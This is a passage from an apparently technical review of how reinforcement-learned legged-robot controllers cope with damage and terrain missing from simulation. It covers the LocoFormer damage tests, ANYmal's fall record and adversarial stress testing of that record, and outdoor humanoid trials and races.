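
The policy also keeps its memory after a fall. In training, the robot can fall and restart as often as necessary for a random length of time, then makes a final attempt in the same body. Reinforcement learning maximizes the total reward across all these attempts, so the policy gets more reward if it uses an early failure to do better later.

The quantitative results come from simulation. Liu and colleagues tested the policy on 10 commercial and research robots that were not in the training set, in 1,000 environments each. The score is the average progress toward a goal, where 1 means reaching it.

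| Policy | All 10 robots | TRON1, a biped without ankles |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Policy told the robot's dimensions, with a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Policy with a different type of memory network | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The gain on TRON1 after five seconds is good evidence of adaptation, because the only difference is the extra experience. In another simulated test, the researchers doubled the training ranges and ran 50,000 episodes per setting. The robots stayed up longer when they had more time to adapt, though neither experiment involved damage.

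### Locked knees, stilts and missing legs

Liu and colleagues ran the damage tests on real Unitree robots and described what happened, but did not report the number of trials. They say that training did not include some of the changes. The paper does not make clear whether it included the others.

| Change | Reported behavior | Nearest thing in training |
|---|---|---|
| One knee locked | Tipped forward, then walked on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds | Varied joint limits, but no three-legged robots |
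| Wheels disabled | Switched to walking, then back to rolling when the wheels worked again | Both wheeled and walking robots |
| Extra weight | Changed its gait and kept its balance | Varied mass |
| Stilts | Took a few unsteady steps, then walked | Varied leg proportions, but none so long |
| Lower legs cut off | Stepped in place, then walked with large swings of the thighs | No such body |
| Four-legged robot upright on its hind legs | Fell at first, then walked on the third trial | Two-legged robots |

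Extra weight was the change closest to the training conditions, and the missing lower legs were the furthest from them. A locked knee was somewhere in between, because it behaves much like a joint with very narrow limits. The paper gives neither the weight used in the test nor the range used in training.

It is unclear whether training included failing motors. Liu and colleagues write that the policy trained "under heavy online perturbations" but do not list them. The project page for *LocoFormer* (2025) says that the body and some physical properties, such as the center of mass, stayed fixed throughout each training episode, so a body that changes in the middle of a walk was new to the policy. Under failure cases, the page gives this as part of the reason the policy may not adapt fast enough to sudden disturbances. It does not say how often that happens.

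It is also unclear whether the robot walked on locked wheels or loose ones, which are different problems. The researchers say they locked the wheels by setting the controller gains to zero, but in the PD formula zero gains produce zero torque, which would leave the wheels free to turn.

Reports also differ on how long the robot with cut legs took to recover. The figure is 7 to 8 seconds in the paper's text but tens of seconds in the caption to its photographs. According to Futurism's *Will Somebody Please Think of the Robots?*, the video shows the robot hobbling "almost immediately". The accounts may be of different runs, or based on different definitions of walking. A table of recovery times over repeated runs would have resolved the discrepancy.

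### Skild AI's public claims

Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) presents the same demonstrations to a wider audience. The company opens the post by warning that robot videos shot in controlled conditions "create an illusion of competence", but it doesn't say how many attempts its own videos took. Under the heading "Broken legs", it explains that it locked the knees in software, so the legs were intact.

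Shorter accounts of the work omit the qualifications. In a tweet quoted by Futurism, Skild AI announced "a robot brain that nothing can stop", although the project page lists failures. The chipmaker NVIDIA says on a customer page that the system learns quickly from "mechanical failures like broken legs" and carries up to 1.5 times the robot's weight, but gives no trial counts for either claim.

In *Skild's Brain Helps Injured Robots Learn To Limp*, an article from the Association for Advancing Automation, the company's founders recall a robot that accidentally broke an ankle during a demonstration for important visitors and limped to the finish. This is more interesting than a staged test because nobody chose the damage to suit the policy. But it is one case, told by the founders, and the journalist notes that a reporter probably would not have heard about a worse outcome.

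In the one comparison in Skild AI's post, a robot running a specialist controller flipped over after its lower legs were cut off. That suggests the damage was a serious challenge. But the specialist had trained on only one body, so the comparison does not show whether memory or variety in training explains the difference. Variety can help by itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) reports that a policy trained on many tasks was more robust than policies trained on a single task. Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, found that transfer to unfamiliar bodies improved with the number of bodies in training.

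### Telling adaptation from wide tolerance

An adaptive policy can give different commands for the same current sensor readings, depending on what happened earlier. A change of gait after damage does not prove adaptation, because even a policy without memory moves differently when a locked knee changes its sensor readings.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an adaptive policy, RMA, with a fixed policy trained on the same ranges, using a simulation of the 19 kg TRON1 robot. Both policies had trained with payloads of up to 20 kg and friction coefficients as low as 0.05. With a 15 kg load, RMA completed 70% of the test segments and the fixed policy completed none. On ground with a friction coefficient of 0.25, RMA completed 95% and the fixed policy again completed none. The fixed policy kept its balance by crouching and walking on its knees, which Dai and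 colleagues counted as failure because they required upright walking. The fixed policy's wide tolerance may therefore have been enough to prevent falls, but adaptation also let the robot keep its normal gait. RMA's score under load varied widely between its three training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

*Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (2020) found a similar split on a real four-legged robot. Fixed policies trained with randomization were good enough for stepping in place and sidestepping, but they tended to fall during a fast pace and a spin, where adapted policies were more consistent. Those policies adapted over repeated trials on the robot, using what Kumar and colleagues put at 4 to 8 minutes of data, so the study doesn't show whether a policy can adjust within a few steps.

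When LocoFormer controlled a robot on its hind legs, the robot walked on the third trial, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to what the policy retained from its earlier falls. But a fixed policy that succeeds one time in three would also succeed within three attempts about 70% of the time. The obvious test is to repeat the sequence many times, keeping the memory in half of the runs and clearing it after each fall in the others, to see whether the memory helps. OpenAI ran a similar test in simulation by wiping the memory of its cube-turning policy. Liu and colleagues report no such test on a real robot.

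An adaptive policy should also be slow to return to normal. When the wheels start working again, the robot should keep walking until the policy's memory contains enough evidence that they turn. The length of that delay would indicate how much the policy relies on the past. For RMA, researchers could record the eight numbers while the robot crosses oil, then feed them to the base policy on a dry floor. If those numbers control the gait, the robot should walk as though the dry floor were slippery.

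## A controller with no recorded falls, and the search that made it fall

The laboratory that developed the blind ANYmal policy later developed one that uses a map of the ground around the robot. Miki and colleagues report "zero falls during all deployments" of the new policy, which controlled a robot on a mountain trail and the winning team's robots in the final of DARPA's underground competition. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, then trained a second network to make the robot fall. This network succeeded on flat ground by adding small errors to the robot's measurement of its own tilt while changing the walking command.

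Miki and Lee worked on both studies, so the attack did not come from a rival group. Shi and colleagues write that they trained the policies they tested, so the network they attacked may be a retrained copy of the one used in the competition.

### A map that is often wrong

ANYmal builds a map of the terrain from laser scanners or depth cameras. Fifty times a second, the policy reads the map's height at 52 points around each foot, up to 48 cm away, so it can raise the robot's legs before they hit a step. In step tests, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, whereas the earlier blind policy began to get stuck at 20 cm. It also walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground, twice as fast as with the blind policy.

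Outdoors, such maps often contain large errors. Stereo cameras struggle to measure the distance to featureless snow, soft vegetation looks like solid ground, and an overhanging branch shows up as a tall obstacle. The policy therefore has a gate that controls how much of the map it uses. A recurrent network first combines the robot's proprioception, the map and its own memory into a provisional summary $b'_t$. The gate then computes

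$$\alpha_t=\sigma\big(g_a(b'_t)\big),\qquad b_t=g_b(b'_t)+\alpha_t\odot l_t$$

Here $l_t$ is a list of features extracted from the map, $g_a$ and $g_b$ are small networks, and $\sigma$ converts each number to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each map feature by its own weight in $\alpha_t$. When these weights are near zero, the final summary $b_t$ contains little that comes directly from the map, and the robot has to rely mostly on what it senses through its legs.

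A network can learn when to discount the map only if some of its training maps are bad. Miki and colleagues used teacher-student training and deliberately gave the student faulty maps. In 60% of cases the map had ordinary noise. In 30% it had large height offsets at each foot, meant to imitate ground that gives way or an error in the robot's estimated position. In 10% the noise was so heavy that the map was useless. They also divided the terrain into cells and shifted the map's height in each one to imitate the transition into vegetation or deep snow.

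Deep snow was therefore partly simulated. To imitate its effect on the sensors, the researchers had let the simulated map show a surface well above where the foot came to rest. But the simulator had no ground that packs down or drags on a leg, so ANYmal had not practiced on soft ground before it walked through snow.

The gate may matter less than training on faulty maps. In a simulated ablation, students with and without the gate imitated the teacher about equally well when the map was very noisy, and the gate helped mainly when the map was good. Students without a memory did worse. Miki and colleagues report no results for a student trained only on clean maps, so they did not measure how much the simulated map errors contributed outdoors.

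### Four kilometres without a fall

The hike was a 2.2 km loop on the Etzel, a Swiss mountain, with 120 m of climbing and slopes of up to 38%. The ground included wet rock, high steps and tree roots. ANYmal reached the summit in 31 minutes, four minutes faster than the time on the signpost, and finished the loop in 78 minutes, two more than a hiking planner suggests. It stopped only so that people could reattach a shoe and change the batteries.

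The DARPA final took place in September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. *CERBERUS in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Miki and colleagues, 2022) describes a course with rails, hoses, stairs, gravel, and steep and slippery passages. The longer technical account, *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022), gives distances of 240, 687, 311 and 500 m for the four ANYmals in the deciding one-hour run, and none of them fell.

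This is a better record than most in the field because it includes the distance covered. By the rule of three, no falls in 1.7 km is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 falls per kilometre. Adding the hike raises the distance to 3.9 km and lowers the bound to about 0.8 falls per kilometre, if the trail and the cavern were equally risky. Miki and colleagues give no distances for their other deployments in snow, forests and towns, so those cannot lower the bound further.

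The four robots spent a total of 214 minutes on the competition course but were operating for only about 104 of them, according to the team's figures. No falls in 104 minutes is compatible with an average of one fall every 35 minutes. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* puts the mean time between falls of its four-legged Spot robot at hundreds of hours, even with the conventional controller it used before adding a learned policy. Demonstrating a mean of 200 hours with 95% confidence takes about 600 hours without a fall. Boston Dynamics' test fleet runs for more than 2,000 hours a week, but no competition could provide even 600 hours of walking. ANYmal may have been just as reliable as Spot, but the final was too short to show it.

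The team also reduced the risk by holding the robots' speed at 0.7 metres per second, although they could exceed 1. A cautious navigation planner steered them around high rails where it could, and in one place it avoided sending a robot up a staircase. The 1.7 km record therefore covers ground the planner had already classified as passable.

Some robots stopped without falling. In a preliminary run two days before the final, one ANYmal caught a foot in a railway track. It tried to keep walking, and the current its motors drew shut it down. During the final, a moving obstacle trapped another robot for the rest of the hour, and the supervisor did not know because the robot was out of radio contact. A third robot was stuck on a scaffolding pole for about 20 seconds. Tranzatto and colleagues trace the last two incidents to the planning software and the map. The trapped foot is closer to a failure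 of the walking policy, and Miki and colleagues acknowledge that their policy cannot free a leg from a narrow hole. They also warn that the robot might step off a narrow cliff, because the policy moves the robot as if the ground continues where the map has a gap.

### Training a network to cause a fall

Shi and colleagues' adversary is a neural network that receives the same readings as the walking policy and chooses a disturbance 50 times a second. The researchers wanted disturbances that a robot might really meet, so they set narrow limits:

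| What the adversary changes | Limit in each direction |
|---|---|
| Commanded walking speed, forward and sideways | 0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning speed | 0.5 radians per second |
| Error in the measured roll, pitch and yaw | 3° |
| Force on the feet | 15 newtons |

Fifteen newtons is about 3% of the weight of a 50 kg robot. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so an error took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°. The researchers did not disturb the joint sensors because modern ones are almost exact. A robot's estimate of its orientation is less reliable because it depends on noisy motion sensors and an imperfect model of the robot.

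The adversary learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, with the walking policy frozen. At each step its reward was

$$r_t=-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+c_1\,g_z+c_2\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2)+c_3\sum_j\max\!\left(\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}}-1,\;0\right)$$

The first term subtracts a point from the adversary's score for every step before the robot fails, so faster falls score higher. The other terms reward progress toward a fall. The quantity $g_z$ is −1 when the body is level and rises as it tips over, and $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches. The sum grows when a motor's torque $\tau_j$ exceeds its limit. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ weight the terms.

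Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, reversing the reward of a walking policy so that the adversary gained from whatever made the robot walk worse. The robot walked badly but did not fall. A walking reward consists mostly of points for following commands and penalties for wasted effort, and the adversary can keep collecting those penalties only until the robot falls. With the full reward, the adversary learned to topple the robot in 240 rounds of training. Removing the terms for tilt and shaking, or the term for torque, raised this to 650 or more.

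Without further constraints, the adversary's output switched abruptly between extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do. The researchers therefore penalized large weights in the adversary's network. This limits how sharply its output can change when its input changes slightly, so the resulting errors drift smoothly.

### Three degrees but not two

In simulation, no single type of disturbance within these limits made the robot fall, whether it was changes in commands, orientation errors or forces on the feet. Every combination of two types did, as did all three together. A laboratory that tests its robot against pushes and sensor noise separately could therefore miss this weakness.

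On the real ANYmal, Shi and colleagues used only commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. With errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on a flat indoor floor, and the researchers protected the hardware by stopping the test before the robot hit the ground. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up. The simulation had predicted both results.

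The researchers do not state how many times they ran the real test. This matters less than it would for a claim of success, because one run is enough to show that a weakness exists. The real test matched the simulation at both error sizes, which is good evidence that the adversary had not merely exploited a flaw in the simulator. The 2° result does not prove that errors that small are safe, because it comes from shrinking the orientation errors of an existing attack. An adversary trained from the start with a 2° limit might find a different sequence that works. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness, and that each training run tends to settle on one kind of attack.

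Controllers that don't use neural networks can have the same weakness. With the same limits on commands and orientation errors, an adversary also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 running a conventional controller, which plans its movements from an explicit model of the robot.

### Four standard tests and 100 volunteers

Shi and colleagues' most striking comparison concerns a much simpler policy, which walks blind, has no memory, and was trained without random pushes. The figures below are therefore not direct evidence about the competition policy.

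The simulated robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis pushed its body. The researchers compared their adversary with four standard tests from the robotics literature: a constant push in a random direction, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes in random directions that changed at the same rate, and a single shove lasting 0.2 seconds. The adversary made the robot fall every time with the same force available, whereas none of the four standard tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials.

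If each test had its own 1,000 trials, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.3%. That bound applies to pushes drawn at random in the same way, but not to pushes timed to the robot's movements, however many random trials are run.

Random pushes miss such sequences because so many sequences are possible. Suppose toppling the robot takes seven pushes in a row, each in the correct one of eight directions. A random sequence would get all seven right about once in two million attempts. The adversary chooses each push based on how the robot is moving after the previous one. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (2024) makes the same objection to training with forces that ignore the robot's current state, and instead trains the walking policy against a learned disturbance that depends on that state.

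People can also watch the robot and time their pushes, so Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to try to make it fall. Each used joysticks for five minutes to push the simulated robot and change its sideways and turning commands. In more than eight hours of combined attempts, only three volunteers succeeded.

To compare the adversary fairly with the volunteers, the researchers trained another one that could not read the joints and could change its output only five times a second. It toppled the robot in 1.38 seconds on average, while the three successful volunteers averaged between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds. The robot also rolled over faster when the adversary toppled it. The volunteers had only five minutes to learn an unfamiliar game and might have done better with practice. Still, they searched for the robot's weak points more systematically than researchers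 usually do when they shove a robot for a video.

The falls found by the search seriously weaken evidence from hand-picked disturbances, such as OpenAI's pen and plush giraffe. People tend to pick disturbances that look severe, but a robot's weak points may depend on the timing of a small push or on a sensor error that nobody watching would notice. Withstanding the giraffe is poor evidence that a policy can withstand milder disturbances, because the mild ones that could make it fail are hard to think of.

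### How likely is such a sequence?

A defender of the policy can reply that the adversary's sequences may almost never occur in use. The adversary reads the robot's state and picks the worst sensor error for each moment, but real sensor errors are not chosen to make the robot fall. The adversary also controls the walking command, and an operator or planner has no reason to change direction exactly when the tilt estimate is most wrong.

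In response, Shi and colleagues compared the robot's estimated orientation with motion-capture measurements of its true orientation as it crossed a flat indoor floor. The error peaked at almost 3°, and they cite earlier work showing that it tends to grow on rough or slippery ground or when something pushes the robot. They conclude that the risk of such a failure in operation is "non-negligible".

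The measurement shows that errors of this size occur, but not whether they occur in the order that causes a fall. The competition record suggests that their size alone is harmless. If errors approach 3° on a flat floor, they probably reached that level many times during 1.7 km of rails, gravel and slopes, and no robot fell. In simulation, the orientation errors also didn't make the robot fall when they were the only disturbance. The risk depends on how often a harmful sequence of errors coincides with a badly timed command or force on the feet, which neither study measured.

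The two studies are still compatible. A policy that fell once every 10 km on average would complete both the hike and the final without falling about two times in three. Falls that rare would hardly show up in a research group's record, but a company with a large fleet would see them regularly. Boston Dynamics, for example, says its Spot robots have walked more than 250,000 km in total.

Adaptive stress testing could estimate the risk more directly. This method, described in *ROBOGATE* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Shi and colleagues' adversary instead treats every sequence within its limits as equally acceptable. If the researchers had fitted a statistical model to their recordings of real orientation errors, they could have penalized the adversary for unlikely sequences and estimated how often the remaining ones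 would occur.

The paper also contains some evidence that the policy could lose its balance without an adversary. In indoor experiments on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original policy "quickly loses balance", according to a photo caption. Shi and colleagues call these perturbation experiments but do not describe the disturbances in detail or say how many attempts they made. Miki and colleagues had earlier shown the robot keeping its balance on a slippery platform, so the policy evidently coped with some slippery surfaces and not others. A mattress and a wet whiteboard are much more ordinary than a precisely timed sequence of sensor errors, and losing balance on them is evidence against treating "zero falls" as a general property of the policy.

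### Training against the adversary

Shi and colleagues then repaired the policy by training it further in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the adversary's in 5% of cases. They kept the share low because too many such attacks make a policy overcautious. Afterward, newly trained adversaries could not topple a robot running the policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot withstood the new attacks while an operator added further disturbances, and it kept its balance on the whiteboard and the mattress. In ordinary walking across four kinds of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second.

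OpenAI had found that random networks worked better than learned adversaries for training its robot hand, but it judged them by how well the trained policies performed in a randomized simulation. Shi and colleagues looked for the smallest disturbance that would cause a failure. A policy can perform well in a randomized simulation and still fail under a small disturbance.

In the same study, Shi and colleagues tested the effect of random pushes in simulation. They trained one policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons and a similar one without them, then trained an adversary against each. The policy trained with pushes withstood stronger attacks on every type of terrain, but it still fell to an adversary limited to the same 100 newtons. Further training against the adversary let it withstand still stronger attacks. Random pushes therefore made the policy more robust, but not against every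 sequence of pushes within its training range.

A failed attack on the repaired policy is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different search might still succeed. The researchers showed this with the simpler policy, which they retrained until it could resist an adversary that pushed the robot sideways in only one direction. A new adversary that could push both ways then toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing in the direction the retraining had left out.

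Manufacturers face the same problem with policies already in use. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues at ANYbotics, which makes ANYmal, warn in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) that rare but serious failures can persist in policies whose average performance is high. They use a network to predict which situations are likely to end badly, so that training can return to those situations more often. They report that the approach also works on two of the company's production systems. At Boston Dynamics, when a robot falls and engineers can reproduce the fall in simulation, they add that scenario to the policy's training or tests.

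## Humanoid robots outdoors: papers, company videos and public races

A two-legged robot has less time to correct a mistake than a four-legged one. During each step its whole weight rests on one foot, and it tips over that foot like an upside-down pendulum. If the center of mass is at height $h$ and has moved a horizontal distance $x$ from the foot, then

$$\ddot{x}=\frac{g}{h}\,x$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The solution grows exponentially, and $x$ doubles about every $0.7\sqrt{h/g}$ seconds. For a center of mass 0.9 m up, which is plausible for a robot 1.6 m tall, that is about 0.2 seconds. The robot has to put its other foot in the right place before the lean becomes too large, and mud or snow can delay that foot or let it slide.

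Humanoids have still walked outdoors on ground that their simulators did not contain. The evidence comes from research papers, company statements and public races.

### Digit on trails and steep streets

In spring 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took the humanoid Digit on five local hikes totaling about 6.9 km. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues, 2024) describes trails with loose rock, ruts, tall grass, wood chips, mud and standing water. Digit also walked on sand. It used a single blind policy throughout, a transformer that reads the last 16 time steps, or about a third of a second.

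The researchers first trained the policy to reproduce recordings of walking on flat ground, most of which came from an older policy running in simulation. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on simulated rigid terrain, with bumps up to 2.5 cm, obstacles up to 5 cm, hills, and slopes of 2% to 20%. The simulator had no soft ground, water or plants.

Digit also walked up and down San Francisco streets with grades of up to 31%. The simulator included slopes but no mud. Its slopes were less steep than these streets, although its hills may have had steeper patches, since the researchers specify the hills by a scale factor rather than by grade.

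Radosavovic and colleagues write that the policy completed all the hikes, but do not count falls or interventions. A robot can complete a hike even if it falls and someone sets it upright. If Digit never fell, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 0.4 falls per kilometre. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier paper on Digit from the same group, reports that the researchers "did not observe any falls" during a week of full-day outdoor tests. But that policy walked on plazas, sidewalks, running tracks and grass fields, which are much easier than a muddy trail.

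On sand, Digit's hip joint followed the same path as on a hard trail, but the motors applied more torque. Radosavovic and colleagues credit the policy with adapting to the sand from its recent history. The joint-level PD loop could explain some of the extra torque. Digit's policy chooses the loop's stiffness and damping as well as the target angles, so comparing those commands on the two surfaces would show how much of the increase came from the policy.

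The method has also worked on a second biped, where it produced the rigid-ground policy with a memory that Luo and colleagues compared with their own policy.

None of this isolates the effect of randomization. In simulation, the Berkeley researchers compared their policy with one trained without the flat-ground recordings and one trained only on them. The final policy did better than both, and it beat the recordings-only policy on slippery ground and under pushes. But the reinforcement learning stage introduced uneven terrain and randomized physics together, so either could explain that improvement.

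### Twenty hours on ice and snow

The longest snow test comes from the Harbin Institute of Technology in China. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a blind Unitree G1 for about 20 hours over one week, on ground that included ice, gravel, slopes and deep snow. They report no failures, even without an overhead support frame, and a longest walk of 3.2 km. If the robot was walking for all 20 hours, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, by the rule of three, is 0.15 per hour, or about one failure every seven hours. The bound is higher if the 20 hours include standing and battery changes.

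Training covered rough ground, boxes, slopes, thresholds and stairs, with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.5. It therefore included slippery surfaces, though the ice may have been more slippery than any of them. The simulation did not include snow that compresses underfoot.

A separate network, the estimator, takes the history of 96 noisy sensor readings and reconstructs 192 numbers that describe the robot and its surroundings, including the friction under each foot, the payload and which feet are touching the ground. The policy receives only this reconstruction, not the readings themselves. During training, the policy's learning signal does not change the estimator, which learns only to make the reconstruction accurate. In simulation, a version without this separation failed to learn even to lift its feet properly.

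This design is useful for studying stand-ins because the G1's policy has no input except the reconstruction, so the estimator's output in snow must drive the robot's steps. ANYmal's policy, by contrast, may not have used the information that the decoder found in it. The G1's estimator has no variable for snow and has to represent it through the quantities it does estimate, perhaps as low friction and odd contact times. Sun and colleagues show that the friction estimate for the right foot fell when that foot stepped from brick onto smooth marble. The same recording in deep snow would show how the estimator represented the snow.

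Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that the robot completed the 3.2 km hike "without any human assistance". They mean physical help, because operators chose the speed and direction throughout. The operators also judged which ground the robot could cross, and Sun and colleagues note that its abilities closely matched those judgments. The hike therefore covered only ground that a person watching the robot considered passable. It is still strong evidence that a policy trained without snow can walk on snow, and much better evidence than a short clip, because it covers hours of walking.

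Sun and colleagues, like the Digit researchers, report no snow test of a policy trained without randomization. Another laboratory could probably run one, since the G1 is a commercial robot and Sun and colleagues promised to release their code. It could train two policies that differ only in whether friction, payload and the other settings vary during training, then walk both along the same snowy path.

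### What counts as a failure in newer papers

Humanoids in several 2026 papers use a depth camera to handle ground that a blind robot can't, such as gaps and stepping stones. In *SSR*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an AgiBot X2 to predict where its swinging foot will land and steer that foot away from edges. On their hardest simulated stairs, the robot's 22 cm foot had only 3 cm to spare. The G1 in *RPL* (2026) had to cross a 50 m course with a 20° slope, stairs, and stepping stones 25 cm wide and 60 cm apart.

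The four records use different units and different definitions of failure:

| Record | Amount of walking | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radosavovic and colleagues, trails | 6.9 km | Not defined | Not counted |
| Sun and colleagues, ice and snow | About 20 hours | Not defined | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues, outdoors | One walk of 1.3 km in 40 minutes | A reset or misstep | 0 |
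| *RPL*, obstacle course | 10 runs | A single misstep | 4 |

The *RPL* result looks the worst but is the most informative about reliability. The researchers fixed the course and the number of runs, and report that six of the ten runs succeeded, two ended on the stepping stones, one ended on the stairs and one failed because of the 2 kg payload that the robot carried in half the runs. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%. By contrast, Kamohara and colleagues counted a failure on sand and gravel only when the robot could not stay upright and a person had to intervene. Under that rule, some of the missteps on the stepping stones might not have counted.

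The walk by Yu and colleagues had no missteps, which is consistent with a rate of up to 2.3 per kilometre. This doesn't show that their policy is better than the one in *RPL*, because a normal outdoor route rarely requires the robot to land on a 25 cm stone.

A list of terrains crossed can also combine the abilities of several policies. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a G1 climbed platforms of up to 32 cm, crossed 50 cm gaps and ran at 2.5 metres per second. It used specialized policies for stairs, platforms and running, and a general one for other walking. The robot had to stop and stand before changing policies. The researchers also published a photograph, rare in this literature, of the robot slipping and falling after it stepped on the edge of a stair.

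### Company statements about cold

Cold mainly changes the robot. It thickens grease, makes joints harder to turn and reduces the power batteries deliver. A simulator can imitate much of this by varying joint damping and motor strength. Radosavovic and colleagues, for example, varied damping from 0.3 to 4 times its normal value. Snow is harder to imitate by adjusting the simulated robot because it changes the ground.

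The Chinese company DEEP Robotics says its DR02 humanoid works at temperatures from −20 °C to 55 °C and withstands heavy rain and high-pressure water jets, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*. These hardware specifications do not imply that the robot can walk on ice, since it could meet the temperature rating on dry ground.

A company video of a humanoid crossing snow would be better evidence on that point. To judge the robot's reliability, viewers would need to know how many attempts it made and how often people caught, lifted or restarted it. They would also need to know whether an operator steered around the worst patches, as the operators in Harbin could. A list of the simulated terrains and randomized settings would be needed to tell whether snow was new to the policy. Even uncut footage shows little walking time. A robot that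 falls once a minute on average could still go three minutes without falling, and the company can choose which three minutes to publish.

### The Beijing half-marathons

Beijing's E-Town technology district held a half-marathon for humanoids in 2025 and again in April 2026. In 2025, six robots finished the 21.1 km course. Smithsonian Magazine's *A humanoid robot just beat the human world record* puts the number of starters at 21, while China Daily (2026) puts it at 20. Many robots fell repeatedly, spun out of control or had their heads come off. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide the robots throughout the race.

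Six of the 21 teams finished the race, a rate of 29%. That figure is exact for this race, but as a forecast for a similar group of teams, it is compatible with a finishing rate from 11% to 52%. It doesn't measure how often robots fell, because a robot could fall, get up with help and still finish.

Flash, a robot from the phone maker Honor that navigated on its own, won the 2026 race in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of 57:20. A remote-controlled robot crossed the line sooner, in 48:19, but the rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, which made its official time about 58 minutes. According to Li Wenyao, who covered the race for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the rules also allowed people to help autonomous robots, but only in four kinds of situation. TVB's *2026 Beijing robot half-marathon drew over 100 teams and 300 robots* (2026) reports that a remote-controlled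 Honor robot crashed into the barrier beside the track.

Li also writes that nearly 40% of the robots achieved autonomous navigation. But almost four weeks before the race, the Beijing government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026) had already reported that 38% of teams were entered in the autonomous category. Some of those teams' robots may not have navigated autonomously in the race.

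### Why a list of entrants helps

A race determines which attempts count before anyone knows the results. The organizers announced the 2026 format in December 2025 and closed registration on March 10, about six weeks before the start. They also chose the date, course and finish line. A laboratory can leave failed trials out of its paper, but a robot that breaks down during a race is still listed as a starter. DARPA's underground competition had the same advantage. The public record includes the 15 or so robots that failed to finish the 2025 race, whereas nobody outside Berkeley knows whether Digit made any unsuccessful hikes.

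Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) covers the records and the falls at Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026. The presence of spectators doesn't establish how often robots fail, because widely shared clips of falls are as selective as clips of successes. Calculating a failure rate requires a full list of starts and results.

The list also has to record teams, robots and starters separately. More than 100 teams entered the 2026 half-marathon with more than 300 robots. If 50 robots from 50 different teams had finished, the success rate would have been about 50% per team but 17% per robot. There may also be fewer starters than entries, because a team may withdraw after a poor rehearsal. More than 70 teams took part in a full overnight test of the race a week earlier, according to the Beijing government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026).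 The rehearsal let teams fix problems on the actual course, so the race measured the performance of prepared robots on a known route.

### Why races say little about randomization

The course followed city roads with ramps, sharp bends, manhole covers and alternating hard and soft surfaces. An ordinary simulator can closely reproduce most of these, so finishing the course is weak evidence that a policy can handle ground it never met in simulation. Many failures may also have little to do with the walking policy, since a robot can drop out because its battery dies, a joint overheats or an operator steers it into a barrier. In *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (Global Times, 2026), Han Gang, a motion-control engineer at the Beijing company X-Humanoid, said that engineers preparing for a half-marathon must pay closer attention to heat in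 the hip joints.

Han also explained that the company's Tien Kung Omni had learned its odd sprinting posture, with its hands near its face, through rewards in a simulated environment. This shows that reinforcement learning shaped the gait, but not which settings the company randomized. Even if every team published its settings, comparing finishers with non-finishers would be misleading. A wealthy team might use wider randomization and also have better motors and cooling and more time to rehearse, any of which could explain why its robot finished. The improvement from 2025 to 2026 is also hard to attribute to randomization, because the robots, teams and rules all changed.

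A race could test randomization if organizers supplied identical robots and drew lots to decide which ran a policy trained with it and which ran one trained without it. The training would otherwise have to be the same, and each policy would need many starts. To test unsimulated conditions as well, the organizers could cover part of the course with snow or deep sand and keep its location secret until the start.

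## Why an unsimulated condition can be survivable

At least five explanations could explain why a robot succeeds on ground its simulator lacked, and several can be true at once. They predict different results when researchers change one factor and repeat the test.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| A simulated stand-in produced similar forces at the joints | The robot fails if training leaves out that stand-in |
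| Joint-level feedback and soft joints absorb the error | A policy trained without randomization also copes, and stiffer joints cause failures |
| The policy adapts by using its memory | Erasing the memory makes the robot do worse |
| Wide randomization produced a cautious gait | The robot moves slowly or crouches even on ordinary ground |
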